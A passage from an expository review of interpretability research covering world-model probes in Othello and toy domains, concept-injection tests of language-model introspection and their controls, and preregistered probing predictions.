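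Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. In the random-label test, predictions were also more similar for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves.

These results are compatible with the high probe scores. If errors were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴), and one with 98.3% accuracy only 33% of the time. Errors that cluster on certain boards would raise both figures. A probe also measures what is in the activations, while further training shows which structure the network generalises from. The networks may differ in quality as well. Vafa and colleagues report that about 90% of their networks' top predictions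 were legal, although elsewhere they write "nearly 100%", whereas the original synthetic network reached 99.99%. Their result may therefore apply less to that network than to weaker ones.

### Concepts in small groups

If a network can represent some parts of its world and not others, researchers should test those parts separately. In the preprint *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) did this with finite groups. A group is a set with an operation that follows a few rules, such as the numbers 0 to 99 under addition, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. They trained transformers and simpler networks to give the result of the operation for any two elements, then looked for three concepts not stated in the training data.

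The first was commutativity, the fact that 30 + 40 equals 40 + 30. Early in training, the networks gave consistent answers to such swapped pairs, but only because they gave nearly the same answer to every question. As the networks learned, consistency on swapped pairs rose faster than consistency on other pairs with equal sums, such as 30 + 40 and 20 + 50. Swapped pairs also had more similar activations, but this is weak evidence because they contain the same two numbers, and a transformer would probably give them similar activations anyway. A network trained on a group where order matters would be a useful negative control. Kvinge and colleagues call the learned notion of commutativity "not robust".

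They found better evidence for subgroups, smaller groups inside the larger one, such as the even numbers. Linear probes could often detect whether both elements belonged to a given subgroup, and did worse on random sets of the same size. This control resembles Hewitt and Liang's random labels. It also covers much of what an untrained network would test, because the input code treats all elements alike, so before training a subgroup should be no easier to detect than a random set. The result varied between runs. Some networks computed the group operation correctly while probes for the subgroup scored close to chance.

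The third concept was the identity, the element that changes nothing (here 0). Accuracy on sums with 0 improved only as fast as overall accuracy, and no network could reliably give g + 0 = g for a number g it had not received in training. Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether the networks lacked the concept or the tests failed to detect it. The test with unseen numbers was very demanding because the input weights for such a number are never trained, so the network has little basis for linking it to the matching answer. A positive control, such as a network built to copy the other element whenever one of them is 0, would show whether the test can detect the concept.

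### Beyond the closed world

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and finding very similar board features across models. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one network. However, training on one game cannot show what the same architectures learn from ordinary text.

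The synthetic games suit the claim unusually well because the board and the player to move determine the legal moves, and the training data contain 20 million games played without strategy. The championship network was trained on far fewer games, all played with strategy, and it failed the behavioural tests.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, with more than 99.99% of the variance explained. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. As a positive control, they ran the same search on a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law each time.

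Large language models have also answered correctly while failing a consistency test. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every fully specified one. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it treated the same further clues as valid for both only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may well score higher.

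Li and colleagues speculate that researchers can hope to find, at most, local world models in general-purpose systems. If they are right, a researcher who finds one in a language model would have to state which inputs it covers and test it on inputs outside that range.

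## Reports of injected concepts, and questions that should be answered no

The researchers who edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board checked whether its moves changed. Since 2025, several teams have edited the activations of chat models and then asked the models whether anything had happened. A model that answers correctly may have some ability to report on its own internal state, which these researchers call introspection. But an edit can also make a model answer "yes" for other reasons, so a claim of introspection depends heavily on negative controls.

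### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine models from the Claude family, made by the company Anthropic. The procedure for the concept "bread" was as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record one layer's activations just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words. The remainder, v, is the vector for "bread". Lindsey made such vectors for 50 words.
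3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, replace the layer's activations h with h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept, with the claim coming before the concept or together with it. The order matters because adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", and a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text.

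Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the standard models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The 20% is probably a little high, since Lindsey chose the best of many settings, each tested with 50 trials, but that selection can't plausibly turn a rate near zero into 20%.

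Some other models failed the trials without an injection. Several variants trained to avoid refusals often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, also made many false reports, and none identified injected concepts more often than it made false reports.

### Two controls

Trials without an injection measure how often a model falsely reports an injected concept under ordinary conditions, but they can't show how an injection affects its answers in general. If the injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question, it will answer yes when there is an injection and no when there isn't, just as an introspective model would. To test for this, researchers inject the same vector and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is no.

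| | Question about injected thoughts | Unrelated question, correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | False-report rate | Normal error rate on the question |
| Injection | Reported detections | General shift towards "yes" |

Lindsey asked the model 20 unrelated questions, half factual ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and half about the model itself ("Do you get tired?"). Injecting concepts did not make it answer yes more often. At high strengths its answers became incoherent, but still not affirmative.

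### Does 1 + 1 = 3?

A forum post, *Introspection or confusion?*, argues that this check was too weak and that Anthropic should have presented the control data. It describes a simplified version of the experiment on Mistral Small (22 billion weights) and smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The injected vector was the difference between the activations for a greeting in capitals and those for the same greeting in ordinary letters. The models had to answer yes or no to two questions, one about injected thoughts and one about whether they believed that 1 + 1 = 3.

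The post measures the answers on a continuous scale:

L = ln(p(yes) / p(no))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each word, and the model prefers "yes" when L is above zero. As the injection became stronger, L rose similarly for both questions, and it followed the same pattern across layers. The post attributes the effect to confusion, in which an injection pushes a strongly negative L towards zero whatever the question.

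Counting answers can hide such a shift. Suppose L starts at −2 for the question about injected thoughts and at −5 for the sum, and an injection adds 3 to both. L becomes +1 for the first and −2 for the second, so the model answers yes to the first and no to the second. A researcher who only counts answers will think the injection affected only the question about injected thoughts. The post reports this pattern of answers for Mistral at intermediate injection strengths.

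Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, a preprint, made the same comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with ten concepts, eight layers and five strengths. Without an injection, L averaged −3.96 on the detection question. They subtracted this baseline and counted a detection whenever L had risen above it. By this rule, the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections into the first layer. But L had risen by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The part of the shift that is specific to detection is therefore

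3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03

Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, this difference averaged −0.01, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The 97.3% is also misleading because adding 3.19 to −3.96 gives −0.77, so the model would still have answered no on a typical trial.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.999 for the same model but concludes the opposite, that the "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity. Its evidence is that the control signal averaged close to zero. This is weak support, because an injection can raise L at some layers and lower it at others, as it did for Hahami and colleagues, and these changes then cancel in the average. A general shift would make the control answer move in step with the detection answer.

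### Detection without identification

Detecting an injection means correctly reporting that there was one, and identifying it means naming the concept. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model did both. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored detection and identification separately on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. The table gives each rate as a percentage of coherent answers, at the layer where that rate was highest.

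| Model | Detection | Correct identification | False reports without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |

There were few trials without an injection. A model with a true false-report rate of 9% would have about a 6% chance of making no false reports in 30 trials. Even so, the detection rates are far higher than 9%.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733). Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then fill in a typical word.

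They also report that the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts, but their grading partly guarantees this. They told the grader to be very lenient and to count any related word as correct, so only unrelated words could be marked wrong. (The grader may even have accepted "apple" for the injected concepts "lemon" and "banana".) A fairer test would score exact and related answers separately, then compare the share of related answers with the share obtained by pairing each guess with a concept from another trial. The dominance of one word is still good evidence that most wrong guesses carried little information about the injection.

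Their other experiments depend less on how a wrong guess is defined. In one, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." Qwen's identification rate rose by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4, and it still made no false reports without an injection. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection barely changed, but at the later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

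Continued injection therefore seems to produce many of the correct names by making those words more likely. This makes correct naming weaker evidence of introspection, even under Lindsey's rule about order, because a model could detect an anomaly, say so, and then write the word that the injection made more likely.

### Control questions that resemble the real one

Lederman and Mahowald asked their models Lindsey's 20 control questions with concepts injected, 750 times each. Qwen answered yes less than 3% of the time to all but one of the questions it normally answered with no. The exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", at 22.7%. Llama's only exception was "Do snakes have eyelids?", at 11.2%. By this test, neither model had a general bias towards yes.

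They then wrote controls that more closely resembled the detection question. One prompt told Qwen that a researcher could make it feel that it had hands, and would do so on half of the trials. At one of the best settings for detection, the injected model reported feeling hands 29% of the time, and answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection rate at that layer, averaged over strengths, was 53.9%. At many other layers, Qwen was about as likely to report an injection in another model, shown only in a transcript, as in itself.

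An injection can therefore leave a model's answers to questions about penguins unchanged and still make it agree to strange claims in the format of the experiment. At the best layers, the detection rates remained higher than all of these controls, which is evidence that the detections reflect more than agreement. But subtracting 29 from 54 doesn't measure the effect beyond agreement, because the questions may have started from different values of L.

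The control that asked about another model used a much longer prompt than the question about the model itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald had treated the gap between reports about the model itself and reports about another model as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the reports became about as rare as those about another model. They withdrew the interpretation because length could explain the gap.

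### The reply on behalf of introspection

The best evidence against confusion comes from the continuous measure that the forum post asked for. Lederman and Mahowald calculated p(yes)/p(no) at intermediate layers on trials where the models denied an injection. Injection raised the ratio sharply in the middle layers, and later layers lowered it again. (They give the increase as 10 to 1,000 times in one place and as at least a million times in another.) On the control questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio or left it near its normal value. A uniform shift towards yes can't explain movement in opposite directions. These controls were the plain questions, though, so the result doesn't rule out a bias specific to the experiment's format.

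In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a first exchange with fixed wording, then removed the vector and asked about it. Because the vector was gone and the text was the same in every trial, the model could not be reacting to an ongoing disturbance or inferring the injection from odd text. With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

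On factual control questions, the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 points. This doesn't establish that the effect is specific, because a probability near zero barely moves even when L rises substantially. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to an increase of about 4.4 in L. If the model starts with a 0.002% chance of answering "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater, the same increase takes it to only about 0.16%, which is also a change of less than 0.2 points. Questions on which the model was less certain moved more. Those without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8 points, and those with a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8. In several conditions, the misconception questions moved more than the question about injection. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the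 shift depends on the kind of vector.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, though it never picked two of the nine. Noise alone could not produce this. But detection under that prompt was no better than chance, so the concept can influence a choice without the model recognising an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the model can report interventions.

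Another approach is to ask questions that a model cannot answer correctly just by becoming more likely to say yes. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It could do both only when the concept was injected into early layers.

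A model that seems to detect a disturbed sentence may instead pick that sentence whatever the question is. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested this rival explanation on four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They disturbed one of two sentences by setting random activations to zero or adding random noise, so there was no concept to name. All four models could usually say which sentence was disturbed, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. As a control, the researchers disturbed one sentence and asked a different question, such as which of the two was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would score 50%, but the models stayed above 95% over a range of disturbance strengths.

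That rules out a bias strong enough to override an obvious answer. A weaker bias could still determine the answer when the model has no other basis for choosing, as may be the case with "Which sentence was perturbed?" A more sensitive control would ask a question with no right answer, such as which sentence the researcher prefers. If the models still picked the perturbed sentence, their success at locating it would be weak evidence of introspection.

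Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input, which suggests that they detect anomalies of any kind. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts anomaly detection as introspective access, but only if the model's report depends on the change by an internal route and does not directly translate the change into an answer. A general shift towards yes would fail the second condition, so control questions are necessary under this definition too.

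### From small models to large ones

According to the forum post, its experiments have no bearing on larger models. That is right for its finding that the whole effect was noise, which may not even hold for all small models. In the comments, a reader who repeated the test on Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion weights, reported that the answers to the two questions moved together for some concepts and separated for others, with more separation in the larger model. The results from Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B are also hard to explain by a uniform shift.

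The objection to counting answers applies to models of every size, because it depends only on how strongly the model favours yes or no on each question before injection. It applies to Lindsey's control, since Claude may be so sure that penguins do not live at the North Pole that a shift towards yes would not change its answer. However, even strong injections never produced extra "yes" answers to the control questions. This is some evidence against a uniform shift, because in the small models a strong enough injection changed the control answer to "yes" as well. When Lindsey used another prompt, which asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. The rest of the increase could be detection without identification or a shift towards yes. A control question that Opus 4.1 also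 answers with yes about 20% of the time without injection would help to distinguish these explanations.

Llama 8B can locate an injection even though its yes-or-no answers carry no information about whether one occurred, so a failed yes-or-no test does not show that a model lacks all access to its internal state. But small models' success at locating injections does not show that Claude uses the same ability when it reports a thought. Testing that would require measuring L in Claude for both kinds of question at each injection strength, and researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into its models.

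## Seven small worlds and two failed preregistered predictions

Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, which depend on the colours of the discs, so unsurprisingly it learned an internal representation of the board. In 2026, one researcher asked whether the same reasoning predicts what a network leaves out. They hypothesised that a network encodes a feature if and only if it needs that feature to predict the next token. A feature counted as encoded if a probe, with or without a hidden layer, could recover it from the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

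The researcher tested this on seven small domains and published the results in a forum post without peer review. The researcher says the AI model Claude did much of the programming, including the data pipelines, probes and figures. The researcher registered numerical predictions for two of the domains before training the networks, and the hypothesis failed in both.

All seven domains used the same transformer design, with 0.27 million to 13 million weights. The table gives the probe's score on the trained network minus its score on an untrained one, averaged over five seeds. Asterisks mark the registered predictions.

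| Domain | Feature | Prediction | Gap over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Board | Encoded | 0.344 |
| Bach's music | Chord | Weakly encoded | 0.089 |
| Bach's music | Beat within the bar | Absent | 0.006 |
| City streets | Area of the map | Encoded | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Permutations of eight objects | Running product | Encoded | 0.053 |
| Mazes* | Starting cell | Absent | 0.152 |
| Web logs* | Size of first response | Encoded | 0.168 |
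| Web logs* | Count of large responses | Absent | 0.291 |

For the seventh domain, aircraft tracks, the post reports activation transplants instead of probes. In a transplant, the researcher copies the activations from one point in a sequence into another sequence and checks whether the network continues as if it were in the first sequence's state.

### Three versions of each corpus

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one measures everything that training adds, including simple facts such as which tokens are common. To separate these from real structure, the researcher also trained networks on two damaged copies of the data. One copy had its tokens shuffled within each sequence, so each piece of music kept its notes but lost their order. The other had its tokens shuffled across the whole corpus, which also mixed notes from different pieces.

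In music, the researcher counted a predicted note as valid if it moved by no more than seven semitones. The network trained on real music predicted valid notes 96% of the time, compared with 64% for the one trained on music shuffled within pieces and 56% for the one trained on music shuffled across the whole corpus. The order of notes accounts for 32 points, and the choice of notes within a piece accounts for another 8. A network can reach the remaining 56% without learning any musical structure, because two notes drawn at random from the corpus are often within seven semitones of each other. Without the shuffled corpora, a reader might have credited the whole 96% to knowledge of melody.

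These percentages describe only the network's predictions. The evidence about its internals is a transplant gain of 0.889 at the second layer. The feature was much stronger after the first layer than in the embeddings, so the network seems to compute it from the preceding notes.

The researcher concluded that most of the apparent map of city streets was co-occurrence, meaning which junctions appear in the same routes, although the results had looked like an even clearer success. The networks learned from routes through London, Manhattan and Boston, written as lists of junctions. For London, 99.7% of the next junctions they predicted were adjacent to the current one. A probe could tell which part of the map a junction was in, even for junctions left out of the probe's training, but global shuffling reduced its gain over the untrained network to 0.01. Transplants had a gain of 0.94, but about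 0.74 of this was already present in the embedding table, before any layer had combined information from different junctions.

That conclusion is probably right, but the transplant is weak evidence for it. Copying a junction's embedding into another route has the same effect as changing the name of the current junction in the input. A network that has memorised which junctions are adjacent will then predict a neighbour of the new junction, even if its embeddings contain no geography. A better test would be to probe the embeddings alone in networks trained on routes with the junctions shuffled within each route. Shuffling this way preserves which junctions occur together, so a map built from co-occurrence should still appear in the embeddings.

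Research on language supports the researcher's explanation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives maps in word embeddings from one regularity, that how often two place names occur together depends largely on the distance between the places. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) predicted the coordinates of places around the world from fixed word vectors alone and explained 50 to 59% of the variance, compared with 88 to 91% for earlier probes on the language model Llama-2. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries matched a smaller language model, Pythia-2.8B. When embeddings alone do this well, beating an untrained network is not enough to show that a trained network's later layers compute a map, because the untrained network's embeddings are random too.

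Shuffling can also leave some structure intact. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, studied language models that another team had trained on sentences with their words in random order. They trained a linear probe to predict which of two words came first in the original sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe scored 80.4% on a model trained on normal text, 71.8% on one trained on shuffled text, and 50.2% on one that received no information about position. This was partly because the other team had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed in order. Sentence length was another clue, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words.

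Short sequences also keep some of their order by chance when shuffled. In a sequence of n different tokens, any two neighbours have a 1/n chance of staying together in the same order after a random shuffle. That is 2.5% for 40 tokens but 25% for four, so a corpus of short web sessions is harder to scramble than a corpus of long routes.

Transplanting the flight phase (climb, cruise or descent) produced a gain of 0.47 on real aircraft tracks, 0.31 when readings were shuffled within each track, and zero when they were shuffled across all tracks. Two thirds of the effect therefore did not depend on the order of the readings. A plausible reason is that the data include vertical speed, and a single reading of it is often enough to tell a climb from a descent.

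### The maze

The researcher chose mazes for the first registered test because the information needed for the next step is fairly clear. To continue along a path to the goal, a network needs to know the current cell and the goal, but not the cell where the path began. On 27 May 2026, the researcher registered a prediction that a probe for the starting cell, applied late in the path, would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one. They then generated 100,000 mazes of 8 × 8 cells and trained a six-layer network with two million weights.

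The probe scored about 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one. The gap of 0.152 exceeded the limit, so the prediction failed.

An accuracy of 0.20 indicates only a weak memory of the starting cell, though it is far above the 1/64 (1.6%) expected from random guessing. The probe may also have inferred the start from the current cell and the step number. Six steps into a path, the start is at most six steps away, so a probe can narrow down where the path began if the network represents both clearly. The post reports no control for this. It also doesn't give accuracies for individual cells, so the score could come mostly from a few common starting cells.

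The post labels the starting-cell prediction "P4", which suggests that the registered file contained at least three others, but it gives the outcome of only one of them. The researcher had expected the network to encode a distance in the maze, and it did not. This is the opposite failure, because a feature thought to be useful was absent. The network may simply have found a way to choose steps without computing the distance.

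### A revised hypothesis and two web-log features

The researcher kept the idea that a network encodes a feature mainly because it is useful for prediction, but added an exception called carry-through. Under this exception, attention heads would copy features that have a distinct place in the input, such as the starting cell, to later positions even if the network doesn't need them. The network should still not encode a useless feature that it would have to compute from several tokens. The change explained the starting cell but not the missing distance.

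Four days after the first registration, the researcher registered a test of the new version on 1995 records of requests to a NASA web server. The first feature was the size category of the first response in a session, which the network could copy. The researcher predicted a gap of at least 0.10, and the result was 0.168. The second feature was the number of large responses so far, which the network would have to count. The researcher again predicted a gap of no more than 0.10, but the result was 0.291.

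An obvious alternative explanation for the second result was that the probe was reading position, meaning how far the session had gone. If 30% of responses are large, the average count of large responses is 0.6 after two requests and 6 after twenty, so a probe can predict the count fairly well from position alone. The trained network represented position more sharply than the untrained one, which could produce a gap between them even if neither had counted anything.

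After seeing the result, the researcher ran two controls for position. One used only activations from a fixed position, so position was the same in every session. The other predicted the count from position, then probed for the residual. The gap remained above 0.10 in both and was 0.220 under the stricter one, so position explained about a quarter of the original gap.

The researcher chose these controls after seeing the data, which is a weakness, but the choice could only have helped the hypothesis. A control that brought the gap below 0.10 would have been a reason to call the prediction correct, and neither did. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules small language models retain, has a stricter policy. It records later changes to its plan as dated amendments and does not use analyses chosen afterwards to decide whether a prediction was correct. Under that policy, the verdict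 on the count is based on 0.291, and 0.220 is only evidence about the cause.

Other studies have included position controls in their main design. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, used probes to predict whether the output of one of a language model's tool calls supplies an input to a later call. A probe given only five numbers describing the order of the calls reached an AUROC of 0.792 (0.5 is chance). Adding the trained model's activations raised this to 0.869, and adding an untrained model's activations lowered it to 0.738. Sun and Kazakov attribute the difference of 0.131 to training, but part of it arises because the untrained model's activations added thousands of uninformative numbers that made the probe worse. The gain of 0.0775 over position alone is a safer estimate of what the trained activations contribute.

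Another option is to shuffle the labels while preserving their positions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives each sequence another sequence's full series of labels, so a control probe can learn only what is typical at each position. When the label was a running product of permutations of three objects, the control probe scored about 0.177, close to chance for six answers, while the probe trained on a transformer with the real labels scored 0.938.

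### What the dated predictions prevented

The researcher registered the predictions with git, which records each change to a set of files with a date and an identifier calculated from the contents. Anyone can look up the two entries and read the limit of 0.10, although the dates may not prove when the predictions were made.

Without that limit, a researcher who believed the hypothesis could reasonably have explained away the maze result by calling an accuracy of 0.20 low and the starting cell "weakly present". The unregistered domains left room for this kind of interpretation, and the researcher counted a gap of 0.089 for chords as weak confirmation and a gap of 0.053 for the product of permutations as a small positive result. If the registered limit of 0.10 had applied to every row, the permutation result would have counted as a failure, because the hypothesis predicted that the network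 would encode the product.

The dates also show that the revised hypothesis, carry-through, made only one successful prediction, the first response. The researcher also counts the starting cell, for two successes in two advance tests. But the researcher invented carry-through to explain the starting cell, and the record from before that test contains the opposite prediction.

One successful prediction is little evidence for carry-through, because a cruder hypothesis fits the results better. If training makes almost any fact about the earlier input easier to read, the starting cell, the first response and the count should all show a large gap, and all three did. The feature that carry-through predicted would be absent even had a larger gap than the one it predicted would be present, though the two scores may not be on comparable scales.

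### Had the networks learned their tasks?

It is fair to test whether a network encodes what its task requires only if the network has learned the task. For streets, music, aircraft and Othello, the researcher checked whether the next token was valid. Only 82.2% of the Othello network's moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the original network trained on synthetic games.

The two registered domains had no such check. The researcher reported only perplexity, which was about 1.55 in both domains. This means that when predicting the next token, the network was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.55 equally likely tokens. The post doesn't report a simple rule's perplexity for comparison. Many steps in a maze follow a corridor with only one way forward, so a network may not need to learn much to reach a low perplexity.

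For the web logs, the post gives the same range, 1.54 to 1.58, for the real corpus and both shuffled ones. Taken at face value, this means that the order of requests and their grouping into sessions barely helped the network make predictions. The web logs would then be a poor dataset for comparing useful features with useless ones.

If sessions do differ, however, the count of large responses may be useful. Suppose half the visitors mostly read text, with 10% large responses, and half download images, with 60%. After five requests with no large responses, the chance that the next one is large is about 11%. After five requests with four large ones, it is about 60%. A good predictor would therefore keep a count, and the failed prediction would reflect a mistake about which features the task requires, not a flaw in the original hypothesis. The matching perplexities suggest that any benefit from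 the count was small, but a registered comparison of predictions with and without it would have shown whether it helped before anyone trained a probe.

The gap between trained and untrained models still shows that training changed what a probe could decode. It cannot show that the feature was unnecessary, and the failure of both preregistered predictions depends on that part of the claim.

### Why networks learn features they do not need yet

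The strict hypothesis was doubtful before the researcher registered it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) had already reported that transformers encode information beyond what the next token requires. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn explained how this can happen in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (March 2026). They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal next-token predictor would not need it there. Training can still produce such a feature in two ways. In pre-caching, the network computes the feature at one position for use at a later one. In circuit sharing, the network needs the feature at some other position but computes it everywhere because the same weights operate at every position.

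Rofin and colleagues tested this with sequences whose first half is random and whose second half repeats the most frequent token so far. During the first half, knowing the most frequent token doesn't help predict the next one, but probes could still recover it. When they blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing during training, the probes did much worse. In Othello, their networks also encoded squares that had no effect on the next legal moves, though less well than squares that did.

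Circuit sharing could explain the maze result without carry-through. At the first step of the path, the starting cell is the current cell, so the network has to find it in the input. The same weights operate at every later step. Rofin and colleagues' method of using separate weights for early and late positions could test this explanation. If the gap for the starting cell disappeared, the gap would have come from shared weights.

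### Carry-through and copying

The researcher thought carry-through had only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test, and about a 40% chance of merely restating how the residual stream works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had described attention heads as reading information from one token's residual stream and writing it to another's. Information added to the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A reader of this description would already expect early inputs to leave traces at later positions.

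Pimentel and colleagues had argued that a network loses no information if it gives different inputs different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, standard transformers almost surely do this, both with random weights and after training. In this sense they encode every feature of the input, so a hypothesis about which features are "encoded" can only concern how easily a particular probe reads them. The registered limit of 0.10 defined what counted as encoded.

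The theorem also raises a problem for calling carry-through a property of the architecture. An untrained transformer has the same attention layers and residual stream as a trained one. If architecture alone carried the first response forward, a probe should read it about equally well from both networks. The gap between them was 0.168, so training must have made the information easier to read, and carry-through does not explain why.

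A sharper test would start every sequence with a random token unrelated to what follows. The token wouldn't help prediction at any position, which would rule out both pre-caching and circuit sharing as explanations. If the token were still easier to decode at late positions in the trained network than in the untrained one, that would be a new effect to explain. If it were equally easy to decode in both, ordinary copying would be enough to explain the result.

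## Registered predictions, sealed test sets and the dispute over them

The post on the maze study seems to leave out some of its registered predictions. A registration ledger prevents this by listing every registered prediction with its result. *Natural Ungrokking*, a workshop paper by two researchers, includes a ledger of 42 predictions, 12 of which failed.

### A rule that a network learns and then loses

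The two researchers wanted to know whether the frequency of supporting examples decides which rules a network keeps. They trained language models with 11.5 million weights and tested whether the models matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", a model should prefer "she" to "he", even though "he" is more common in the training text. One model trained on web text got 94% of such test items right after 925 training steps but almost none by the end, at step 4,400, although the training text had not changed. It still got items like "Tom cried because" right, where the rule and the more common word agree. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, girls' names and "she" occur together much more often than in the web text, and models trained on it still followed the rule at the end of all nine runs.

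The researchers wrote their predictions, measures and pass marks in a document under version control, froze it, and added later changes as dated amendments. For example, a rule counted as surviving only if accuracy averaged at least 80% over the last tenth of the evaluations. They wrote the scoring programs before reading the results and ruled out adding seeds after seeing a verdict. For the experiments that edited the training text, they wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone and checked that both programs agreed on made-up results.

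Each prediction could pass, fail or be unscoreable. A prediction was unscoreable if a validity check, also fixed in advance, found that the test had not worked properly. For seven of the ten groups of predictions, the researchers also registered a falsifier, a result that would count against the group's hypothesis as a whole.

| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
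| Pilot on the amount of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Survival of rules in the two corpora | 4 | 0 | 0 | not triggered |
| Publicly available models | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| Theory of the critical frequency | 0 | 2 | 0 | not triggered |
| Mechanism of the loss | 3 | 1 | 2 | triggered |
| Restoring the rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | triggered |
| Removing the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | not triggered |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | not triggered |
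| A second rule ("a" or "an") | 3 | 2 | 0 | none |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | not triggered |
| All | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 |

Of the 34 scoreable predictions, 22 (65%) passed. This rate is hard to interpret because some predictions were much riskier than others. Two of the passes were predictions that a tiny or late dose of supporting examples would fail to restore the rule. These were easy to get right because no dose restored it at any time. One of the failures, about how far the rule would collapse in a small public model, missed by only 0.008.

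### The failed restoration

The most important failed prediction was that adding enough supporting examples to the web text would restore the rule. The researchers inserted documents in which "she" follows girls' names and "he" follows boys' names, and removed the same amount of neutral text. They tried several doses, up to three times the density of supporting examples in TinyStories. The rule did not recover in any seed at any dose, which triggered the falsifier.

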